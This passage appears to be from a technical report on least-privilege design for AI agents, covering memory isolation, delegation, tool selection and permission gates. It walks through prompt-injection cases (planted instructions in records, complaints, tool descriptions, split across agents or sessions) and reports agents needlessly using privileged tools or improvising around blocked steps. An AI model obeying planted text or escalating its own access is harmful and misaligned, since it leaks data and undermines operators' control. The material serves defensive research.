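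The simplest option is to keep no memory. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, studied a medical application whose original agent created one conversation at start-up and reused it for every request, so an instruction planted in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. Kearns's redesign prevented this by giving each agent a single call with no history. Keeping no memory makes long-running work harder, however. An agent that spends three days moving a database can't start from nothing each morning, and Kearns notes that multi-step clinical decisions may depend on earlier conversation.

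Giving each user a separate memory keeps one person's notes out of another person's runs. It also keeps useful knowledge from spreading, so ten engineers would each have to teach the agent the same fact about the same server. Separate memories still don't protect one user's runs from each other. If an engineer's agent saves a planted instruction from a web page in the morning, the same engineer's production run can load it in the afternoon.

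With reviewed memory, runs can still share notes, but someone with enough authority must approve each proposed note before other runs can read it. This takes staff time and delays the benefit, and reviewers can become as careless as people who approve tool calls all day. Review also works badly for the working notes of a long job, which change every few minutes. Those notes could go in a progress file that only runs for the same caller and task can read, and that the harness deletes when the task ends. Only general lessons would then need review. Kearns didn't measure memory poisoning, and Microsoft and Anthropic give no figures for it, so the choice between these options is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

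### Passing work to other agents

When an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the narrowing rule still applies. The sub-agent should get only the access its subtask needs, and never more than the agent that created it has. If the support agent uses a sub-agent to translate a customer's letter, the sub-agent needs access only to the letter.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the rule formally. A permission scope has four parts, (R, A, D, X): the resources, the types of action, the classes of data, and the pairs of actions that may not both occur in one session. When an agent with scope 1 delegates to a sub-agent whose role has scope 2, the sub-agent gets:

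(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent may do only what both its own scope and its parent's permit, and it inherits every prohibition from either one. Whatever its parent has already used of the budget also counts against the sub-agent. Otherwise an agent could get round a limit on refunds by creating ten sub-agents, each with a fresh limit. Muruaga proves that under these rules a sub-agent's blast radius can't exceed its parent's. The two can be equal, though, if the operator gives the sub-agent an equally broad role.

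Agents with narrow permissions can still combine to do something none of them could do alone. Suppose one agent reads customer records and writes a summary to a shared folder, but can't send anything out. A second agent reads the folder and emails a weekly report to suppliers, but can't open customer records. A customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to add home addresses to the summary. The first agent adds them and the second attaches the summary to its email, so the addresses leave the company even though a reviewer who checked each agent separately would have approved both.

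Muruaga's forbidden pairs address this case. The policy gate keeps one history for all the agents in a session. If the pair "read confidential data, send outside" is on the list, the gate refuses the email because an earlier agent has read the records. Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. To represent an attacker who had already taken over the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Protection reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.

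The agents also completed less of their real work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

The protection depends heavily on the list being complete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list blocked all 544 data-theft attacks, but removing a single pair let 39.9% of them through. Some tasks also need a forbidden pair. For example, a support agent has to read a customer's record and then email that customer. Muruaga lets the operator declare such an exception before the session starts, but forbidding the pair no longer protects that task.

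The history covers only one session, so, as Muruaga acknowledges, the gate does not stop an attack that reads confidential data in one session and sends it in another. Short runs help in most other ways, but they make this attack easier if each one starts with an empty history. If the weekly report were a separate run, the addresses would still leave the company. To prevent that, the summary would need a label marking it as drawn from confidential records, and the gate would have to check the label before the email was sent.

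Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks for dangerous combinations before any run starts. The method maps the agents, with an arrow from one to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map manageable, it includes only arrows between agents whose permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. It then treats each agent as if it also held the permissions of every agent it can influence, so the record-reading agent in the example would count as able to send email.

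The distance between two permissions is m × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both, and m is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2. In Parisel's invented company, two highly sensitive permissions within one finance team are about 0.01 apart, while one in finance and one in engineering are about 0.22 apart. One agent there seeks access to a restricted item and supplies the evidence for its release, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to release it. Both agents are well below the example's limit of 0.5 for a single agent. The analysis still flags the pair because the first agent can influence a decision about its own access.

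Nobody has tested the method on a real company, so it isn't clear how many of the flagged pairs would matter. It probably raises false alarms, because it ignores timing and assumes any message channel carries influence in both directions. It also treats reading a resource and deleting it as zero distance apart. But because it ignores timing, it could flag the split attack that Muruaga's gate misses, provided the operator has declared customer records and outside email as areas to keep apart. That makes it a plausible way to choose which pairs of agents a person should review.

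### A medical workflow divided among four agents

Kearns's medical application gives some evidence on dividing one job among several agents. It writes reports on hospital visits, with extra steps for Covid-19 cases. Originally, one agent had every tool and all the data. The redesign used four agents with one call each. The first, a router, chose which agents and tools the report needed, without seeing patient data. The second found the patient's records, the third compared X-rays, and the fourth wrote the report. A policy file listed the tools each agent could call, and software blocked the rest.

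Kearns ran both versions with five small commercial models, generating 800 reports and making 500 attacks. Instructions planted in the X-ray database succeeded 31% of the time against the original and 10% against the redesign. The success rate for instructions in the free-text fields of a patient's visit record fell from 42% to 25%. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The redesign took 5 to 72 seconds longer per report, depending on the model and report type, and raised the cost per report by at most 20% for four of the five models.

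These gains don't show that splitting the work helped, because the redesign also moved prompt construction from the user's side to the server, screened requests for known attack phrases, and checked the agents' outputs. Of the 43 attacks that worked only against the original, the policy file stopped 6 and the screening at most another 6. Kearns couldn't attribute the failure of the other 31 to any one control. A single agent with the same server-side protections might have done nearly as well, and Kearns says this is the next experiment to run.

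The results are more informative when the attacks are sorted by goal. Successful attacks that needed something outside the report-writing job, such as another patient's records or an extra tool, fell from 26 in 120 attempts to 3, and none of those 3 disclosed a patient record. Kearns sorted the attacks only after seeing the results, but the sorting alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

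Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the diagnosis. The success rate of these diagnosis attacks fell from 48% to 20% when the planted text came through the X-ray database, possibly because the report-writing agent now saw only the X-ray agent's structured summary. Anthropic also recommends using sub-agents to isolate untrusted text, but warns against trusting their output more than a raw tool result, since a planted instruction can pass through the summary. When the text came through the visit record's free-text fields, the attacks succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts before the redesign and 22 of 30 after. The report-writing agent's task is to read those fields and state a diagnosis, so a false physician's note led it to a wrong diagnosis without needing any access beyond that task.

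## Choosing which tools the role receives

The shop could give its support agent far more tools than the job needs, such as tools for editing any customer record or running database queries. Leaving these out limits the damage the agent can do, provided it can't do the same things with its remaining tools.

### How tools reach the model

The harness sends the model a list of tools. An entry for the support agent might have the name `get_order`, the description "Returns the items, price and status of one order", and an argument format that requires an order number. The model chooses from these entries and does not receive the tools' code.

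Many tools now arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that publishes a list of tools, which the harness fetches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. According to *PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026), mainstream harnesses put every tool from every connected server into the context. An operator who connects a server for one tool can therefore add dozens of others to the context.

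A harness can supply a selection instead, either fixed for the role or changed at each step. Hiding a tool from the model doesn't necessarily stop the harness from executing it. A simple harness can run only the tools on the list it sends, so hidden tools can't run. But another harness might show each role a selection from a large company catalogue and look up every call in the full catalogue. The model could then run a hidden tool by naming it, and models do name tools that aren't on their list. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) report that the small model Llama-3.1-8B did this in 96 of 544 scenarios. A planted instruction could also give the model the exact name of a hidden tool.

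The harness or policy gate therefore has to check each call and refuse any to a tool outside the run's own set. Amazon Web Services' *Secure agent tool usage* warns that if a registry of approved tools exists only as a document, agents go on calling tools that nobody has reviewed. Refusing calls to a tool without hiding it from the model is safe but wasteful, because the model may build a plan around a tool it can't use, waste turns on refused calls, and then look for a workaround, as the agents at PocketOS and Azure did when they hit an obstacle.

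### What models do with tools they don't need

If models always picked the weakest tool that works, an unneeded tool would do little harm until an attacker took over the agent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether they do. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task, five turns and six tools, any of which can finish the task alone. Three tools are ordinary and three are privileged, for example because they use administrator rights, reach more records or skip an approval. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the privileged tools always work.

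In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student who has met all the prerequisites. The enrolment tool returns an error and a request to retry. The small model Qwen3-4B called an administrator tool instead of retrying, and that tool enrolled the student by overriding the normal checks.

Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a privileged tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Across eleven models, the share of over-privileged scenarios ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also stayed below 10%, while six models exceeded 30%.

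Temporary failures caused much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a privileged tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. When Parkinson and colleagues ran two of the Qwen models without any failures, privileged tool use fell from 56.6% of scenarios to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 63.4% to 6.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. An agent whose tools rarely fail would probably misuse privilege much less often than the headline rates suggest.

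In another respect, the rates are too low because they leave out privileged calls that an agent makes after every ordinary tool has failed once, although a simple retry would have worked. In the later study, Kimi K2.5 used a privileged tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether models choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. They added a note such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description, and ran the test with and without an instruction to follow least privilege. In the table, "too early" means before the agent had tried all three ordinary tools, and "safely finished" means the agent completed the task without using any privileged tool.

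| Model | Too early, no note | Too early, note | Too early, note and instruction | Safely finished, no note | Safely finished, note | Safely finished, note and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
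| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The note alone cut premature escalation most on Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. But delayed escalation on that model rose by 15.1 points, because the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a privileged one anyway. Three other models showed the same pattern. The instruction, which advises retrying at the same privilege level, did more to prevent privileged calls altogether. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both. Claude's figures were low mostly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

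A control note about response times didn't reduce escalation on any model, so the benefit seems to come from the information about privilege. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the cost labels with random numbers, most of the benefit remained on the two models they tested. A model would presumably follow a false label as readily as a true one, so the labels must come from a source that outsiders can't edit.

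*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models use skills, which are reusable written guides that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and where to stop. In the first test, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills for email, online shopping or files and had to pick the weakest one that was sufficient for the request. Failure rates over 600 requests ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In the second test, the model received the full text of the right skill, including its limits, and had to name the tools it would use. Failure rates over 1,543 requests ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice and that software outside the model has to enforce them.

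That conclusion is reasonable, but the second set of figures probably overstates the danger. An answer counted as over-privileged if it included any tool outside the reference set, even a harmless one, and 22.8% of GPT-5.4's answers failed because they were empty or unreadable. Many requests were also deliberately ambiguous. When a request nearly spelled out the authority it needed, models chose the wrong skill only 3.3–16.7% of the time.

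None of these agents had real tools. ToolPrivBench returns scripted replies, and in FORTIS the model only names its choices. Stronger models released since then may show more restraint. The tests still show that agents sometimes choose an unnecessary privileged tool with no attacker involved, so leaving such tools out of the role is worthwhile even with a well-behaved model.

### Whether a shorter list makes the agent more accurate

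Small models do better with fewer tools. *HumanMCP* (2026) found that three of them, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, picked the right tool about 10 percentage points less often from a list of 100 tools than from a list of 10. Similar tools seem to cause much of the problem. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a scientific library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, because near-duplicates crowded out the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell as catalogues grew.

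Large models may not become more accurate when given fewer tools. *InData* (2025) gave models either 100 data analysis tools or only those that a verified solution had used. The smaller models did better with the short list, but the large ones did better with all 100, perhaps because the short list ruled out other ways of solving the problem. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found a sharp drop in accuracy when more tools were available, but those tasks were also harder, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of tool count. With a large model, the main reason to choose a short list is therefore safety, though accuracy may also improve.

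The saving in context is more dependable. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) used 29 lightweight tools that took up just over 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads). Heavy MCP servers can add tens of thousands. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so 30,000 tokens of tool definitions add up to 1.5 million input tokens over 50 turns, though caching makes the repeats cheaper.

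### Finding the set a role needs

Luo and colleagues test which tools an agent needs by removing tools and measuring whether the agent still succeeds. An operator could also keep the tools that the agent used most in past runs, but frequent use doesn't show that the agent needed them.

The operator starts by listing every tool the agent can call, which may differ from the tools in its documentation. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Its software finds candidate tools in the agent's code, prompts the agent to use each one, and checks the execution record to confirm that the tool exists. Across 500 test agents, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist.

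Next, the operator sorts the tools by effect. Luo and colleagues sort most of their tools into four classes: reading, writing, sending data out and executing code. They treat every class except reading as high-risk. AgenTRIM's default rule marks a tool as high-risk only if it makes lasting changes. It would apparently class a tool for opening web pages as low-risk, even though an agent can leak its notes by including them in the web address it opens. The four classes are safer for any agent that handles private data.

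The operator then removes one tool, resets the test environment and runs typical tasks again. With the other tools unchanged, the necessity of tool *t* is:

N(*t*) = P(success with *t*) − P(success without *t*)

A value near zero suggests that the tool can be removed. Luo and colleagues applied this measure to a simulated operations assistant with 47 tools from five MCP servers, 21 of them high-risk. Its task was to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With all 47 tools, it succeeded 93% of the time. Its success rate fell to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and to 8% without the tool for creating issues. Removing the terminal, the cloud deletion tool or the email tool made no measurable difference.

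The agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so selecting tools by how often they were used would have kept the terminal. Without it, the agent read copies of the logs through the cloud file tool and still finished the task. With the final tool set, an attacker who planted instructions in the logs could trigger only one high-risk action, creating an issue.

When two tools can do the same job, testing each separately makes both look unnecessary, even though the task fails without both. The operator should therefore keep a removed tool out while testing the next. Testing every combination is impossible, since 47 tools allow about 140 trillion sets. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict which untested sets would work, and it was right 81.4% of the time for sets that kept only 20–40% of the tools. Small losses are also hard to detect, since twenty runs will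 reveal a fall in success rate from 93% to 5% but can't reliably distinguish 93% from 88%.

Across 325 tasks from three benchmarks, the method reduced the average tool set from 45.7 to 9.9 tools. The success rate went from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In AgentDojo's prompt injection cases, the agent carried out a high-risk action 6.1% of the time, down from 58.2%. Most of the remaining cases involved tasks that needed write access. Luo and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated environments where tool results vary less than in a live system, so an operator should repeat the test with the actual model and tasks.

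### Narrowing the list at each step

Every tool on a role's list stays available for the whole run, although the support agent needs its refund tool for only one step. AgenTRIM changes the list as the agent works. The agent first proposes its next calls. If they are all low-risk, it keeps the full set of low-risk tools. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it asked for. If it proposes both kinds, the harness offers only the low-risk tools and postpones the high-risk calls.

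This filter can't stop an agent that proposes a single harmful payment, because the filter then offers the agent exactly that payment tool. AgenTRIM has a second language model approve or reject each high-risk call. That model receives a short summary of the task so far but not the agent's reasoning. The summary draws on tool results, so text planted in them might still influence the model's decision.

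Betser and colleagues report a lower attack success rate on AgentDojo than with any of the benchmark's own defences, and more completed tasks than with the unprotected agent. Attacks succeeded more often without the judge. The added steps made the agent take about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. This overhead is hard to justify for a support agent with three tools, but may be reasonable for an assistant that needs dozens.

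### How a short list can fail

Removing a tool does little if a more general one remains, as the screenshot incident at Azure SRE Agent showed. If the support agent can find a login for the payment system, it can issue refunds without the refund tool by using a shell, which runs any command, or a general web client. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) points out that an agent can often get the effect of a blocked command by editing a file. The paper cites a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. In that test, the classifier's checks did not cover 36.8% of actions.

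The number of tools is a poor measure of how much damage a compromised agent could do. Luo and colleagues instead measure the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from one compromised tool by passing the output of one tool into the next. This measure still counts a terminal and a tool for posting comments equally, although a terminal might do most of what the other tools do. It is often better to replace a general tool like the terminal with a narrow one, such as a log search, or to limit the arguments it accepts. If the job needs a terminal, as most coding does, restricting the tool list gives little protection, and the runtime, network rules and credentials have to limit the damage. The operator should also test whether the agent can still perform each removed action another way.

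A tool run by someone else can change after the operator approves it. For example, the provider of a remote MCP server might rewrite a tool's description or code. A description alone can do harm, because the model reads it as part of its context. Betser and colleagues tested descriptions with hidden instructions to call other tools. These attacks often worked, but none succeeded after AgenTRIM replaced the descriptions with new ones based on what each tool actually did.

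AWS recommends registering each tool and its server with a fixed version, the class of data it handles and a date when the review expires. A harness could also refuse any tool whose name, description or argument format has changed since the review. Neither measure detects a change to a remote tool's code if its description stays the same, so it is better for operators to run tools that handle payments or private records on servers they control.

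Tasks fail when a role lacks the tools they need. Luo and colleagues also tried an older method that works out roles from records of past calls. It kept 21.4 tools per role, more than twice as many as PRISM, yet the success rate fell to 64.2%. The method dropped rarely used tools that some tasks needed and kept high-risk ones that agents called often. An agent that lacks a tool may also improvise, so it should have an easy way to report the gap, and someone should be able to add the tool quickly.

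### Training models to prefer weaker tools

An operator can also choose or train a model that uses less privilege when it has a choice. General safety training doesn't reliably teach this. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. Its harmful-behaviour score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained models for least privilege, first on examples of careful tool choices and then with rewards for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged tool use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. In both the training scenarios and the benchmark, the first call fails and the second works, so the model may partly have learned to expect that pattern.

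Tu and Tu give some evidence on whether a model that learns to stay within the authority a task needs also does so in unfamiliar settings. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 terminal and MCP tasks. On new tasks in the same environment, the share of runs in which it exceeded the authority the task needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On ToolPrivBench, its rate of over-privileged use barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, lowered that rate to 38.1%, and adding a least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%. The training seems to have reduced over-privileged use mainly in situations like those in the training tasks.

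Training only makes an excessive call less likely, whereas a tool that the harness blocks won't run at all. But removing tools doesn't affect how the agent chooses among the rest. If the support agent needs one tool for correcting a single order and another for correcting thousands, training and labels make it less likely to use the bulk tool for one customer, but ruling that out requires the operator to set a rule on the calls, like those the research system Progent enforces.

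## Writing permission rules for each tool call

A policy gate can let the support agent correct one order and refuse a call that would correct thousands. Writing the gate's rules is harder than installing it, because they have to separate the calls a task needs from harmful calls to the same tool, and often the two differ only in an amount or an account number.

### How the gate reaches a decision

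According to Surapani and colleagues, a gate needs information about whose authority the agent is using, the action, its target and its arguments. It also needs the limits of the task, the time and session, and the source of the text that led to the call. The source matters because a request to refund $40 on order 5512 looks the same whether it follows from the customer's complaint or from a line planted in a product review.

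*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call in three stages. It first checks whether the caller's role may use the tool, and refuses any tool that no rule mentions. It then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients. Finally, it checks the number of calls to that tool against a limit for a set period. Refused calls don't count toward the limit, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust it.

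The gate then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. A refusal should give a reason. Progent, a research gate built by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), returns an error explaining the refusal so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. Referral works best when rare, because people grow careless after many prompts. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, though most of the calls they accepted may have been fine.

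The caller's identity matters because the same call can be right for one person and wrong for another. Kodathala's gateway requires users to sign every message with their own secret key and ties each tool call to the latest verified message, so text claiming that the owner has approved something has no effect. Kodathala tested the gateway's rules on nine cases from a study in which 20 researchers attacked live agents for two weeks. The rules stopped all nine. A version that checked only the calls' arguments stopped four and missed the five in which an impostor asked for something the owner could legitimately have requested. Signatures don't help when a planted instruction takes effect in the user's own session, because the call then carries the user's real authority.

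The action also has to be possible only through the gate. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

### The refund rule on three calls

Brooker gives an example refund rule in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. The rule allows a call if the caller is signed in as `refund-agent`, the call goes to the refund tool through a particular gateway, and the amount is below $500. Suppose one customer paid $40 for order 5512 and another paid $500 for order 6120, and both orders arrived broken.

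| Call | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 5512 | Allow | 40 is below 500 |
| Refund $500 on order 6120 | Refuse | 500 is not below 500 |
| Refund $40 on order 5512 again | Allow | 40 is below 500, and the rule doesn't check for earlier refunds |

The third call could happen without an attacker. The payment system might complete the first refund but time out before confirming it, and the agent would then try again. Retrying is usually the right response to a temporary error, and the least-privilege instruction that Parkinson and colleagues tested encourages it.

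The rule limits the size of each refund but doesn't count refunds, so ten calls for $499 each would pay out $4,990, even on an order that cost $40. Separately from the code, Brooker describes a good refund policy that would prevent this. The rule should allow a refund only if it is no more than the customer originally paid and the shop has not already made a refund on that order.

A shop that gives partial refunds could instead require that the refunds on an order total no more than the order's price. Either rule depends on facts that aren't in the tool call. The gateway has to get the price and refund history from the shop's systems, since the agent could be wrong about either. It also has to record each refund as pending before it lets the call through. Otherwise, two calls arriving together could both pass because neither refund is in the records yet.

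Even the corrected rule would allow one full refund on each of a thousand orders. An hourly limit like Kodathala's would slow those refunds. Capping the total money at risk is a separate task from writing the rule for one refund, and Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals across many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

### What a fuller rule contains

*AgentCap* (2026) gives a useful template for writing these rules. For each tool, the operator records the action and resource, the tasks that may use it, any arguments that need a fixed value or a trusted source, the steps that must come first, and the permissions an agent may not hold at the same time. The template could cover refunds as follows:

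| Part of the rule | Refund tool |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | Refund one order |
| Permitted task | A complaint about an order the customer has received |
| Restricted arguments | Order number from the customer's own message; amount no higher than the price |
| Required first | Look up the order and confirm that no refund exists |
| Forbidden combination | Permission to change the customer's payment details |

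The *AgentCap* rules specify what a call may do and don't involve checking for suspicious wording, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing the planted instruction. The team wrote the rules from the tool definitions and task descriptions and froze them before testing.

The wording of a rule also determines what happens when information is missing. If the payment system is down, "refuse if the order already has a refund" lets the call through because the gate finds no refund, while "allow only if the records show no refund" stops it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) prefer the second form for confirmations and authorizations. That form would also have helped Azure SRE Agent, which shut down a virtual machine after its logging service failed partway through the safety checks.

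In NOMOS, the gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores a statement by the agent that the customer has confirmed a refund. Each confirmation works only once, so an agent that retries must ask again. That would catch the duplicate refund even without a check of the refund history, but the customer would have to answer an extra question whenever a retry is legitimate.

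### Why there may be no smallest permission set

Least privilege assumes that someone can identify the least access a task needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption on the published permissions for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, which gives access to services such as Teams and Outlook.

Xu represents a permission set *F* by *A*(*F*), the set of all operations it allows. If a task needs the set of operations *T*, then *F* is sufficient when *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). A sufficient set is minimal when no other sufficient set allows only a strict subset of its operations. A task can have two minimal sets that each allow an operation the other doesn't, in which case neither is the smallest.

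This was the case for 3.2% of the Google tasks and, depending on the type of access, 29.8%, 30.7% or 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks. The 33.3% comes from the smallest Microsoft group, which had only 24 tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the way each company groups its operations, so the rates for real agents' work could be quite different.

For example, an agent that needs to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, could use either of two minimal permissions. The `bigquery` permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, of which 144 change something. The `cloud-platform.read-only` permission allows 565 operations across 27 services, but by Xu's count only 61 change anything. An operator worried about leaks would probably prefer `bigquery`, while one worried about damage would probably prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`.

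A single risk score can hide this choice. Two Microsoft permissions are each minimal for listing and creating OAuth grants (records of the access users have given to apps). One gives access to 355 endpoints, the addresses that software calls to perform operations, and the other to 11, yet Microsoft rates the risk of both as 4 on a scale of 1 to 4.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose the permission set that granted the least extra access. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the set includes administrative functions. In a related test with only minimal options, the models chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when given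 names alone and 79.9% when also given the number of operations. A person approving access would presumably also benefit from seeing the number of operations.

The operator can sometimes avoid choosing between two competing permission sets. Xu points out that a vendor could create a permission covering only the operations the two sets share, which would still be enough for the task. A policy gate can enforce the same limit without waiting for the vendor. But the agent's credential would still allow other operations, so this works only if the agent cannot use the credential outside the gate.

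### Having a model write the rules

Few operators can write a separate rule by hand for every task, and models cannot yet do it reliably. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests models on this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model reads each task, inspects the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the list of correct permissions for each task, and automated tests check whether the agent can still complete the task under the model's policy and whether attacks succeed.

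Tu and Tu report that leading models left out access the task needed and also granted access it didn't need. Simply telling a model to be stricter is therefore unlikely to fix its policies. Their tasks are harder than Xu's multiple-choice test, where every option was sufficient for the task.

Running the task can reveal permissions that a model has granted unnecessarily. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for coding agents by removing one permission at a time, much as Luo and colleagues did with tools, and checking whether the finished code still passes the same tests. The agent's instructions stay unchanged, so any difference should come from the missing permission. However, a permission that matters for a rare failure might look unnecessary if the tests never trigger that failure.

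Organisations often have a written policy that a model could translate into permission rules. Yu and colleagues had a 26-billion-parameter model do this for the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Many of the draft rules could not have worked. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule blocking every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. On the airline tasks, a rule about confirming changes also covered eight tools that only look up information or do calculations.

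Simple automatic checks found such faults by comparing each rule with the tool definitions. They repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts. When Yu and colleagues switched off every check in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked.

A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations through the gate, where the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. An operator with existing logs can run this test with little effort before switching a gate on. The test finds only rules that are too strict, because a missing rule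 blocks nothing.

### Deriving permissions from the request

Progent and another system, PAuth, base their rules on the user's current request. In Progent, a language model uses the request to write an initial policy, which is a list of allowed calls, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The to-do list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding those tools. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, the model might also propose adding an email-sending tool.

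Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to determine whether a new policy would allow anything that the old one didn't. It applies stricter policies automatically but requires approval for broader ones. Even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the rules, the agent therefore can't gain more access without approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates required approval. For those updates, the protection depends on the approver, who has to recognise, for example, that a task that involves reading recent mail doesn't include forwarding the inbox. Progent also has a setting that approves every expansion automatically, which removes this protection.

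PAuth is designed to make permissions match the user's request exactly. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that OAuth permissions usually cover a type of action, such as making transfers, rather than one particular transfer. A $500 spending limit doesn't solve this, because an agent asked to pay $100 could still pay $499.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program. Fixed software then uses the program to work out which calls the bank should expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure so that the agent can't alter it. Chase checks that the balance is over $1,000, calculates that a quarter of it is $300, and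 accepts a payment of that amount to the Citi account. If the agent asks for $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user before paying.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their own benchmark, which is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the 120 command-line tasks. It extends AgentDojo with shopping tasks and contains 100 normal tasks, plus 634 harmful calls that change a value, substitute a tool or skip a condition. PAuth accepted every call in the normal tasks and blocked all 634 harmful ones. A blocked call is one that PAuth would ask the user about, so the result doesn't measure how many harmful calls a hurried user would approve.

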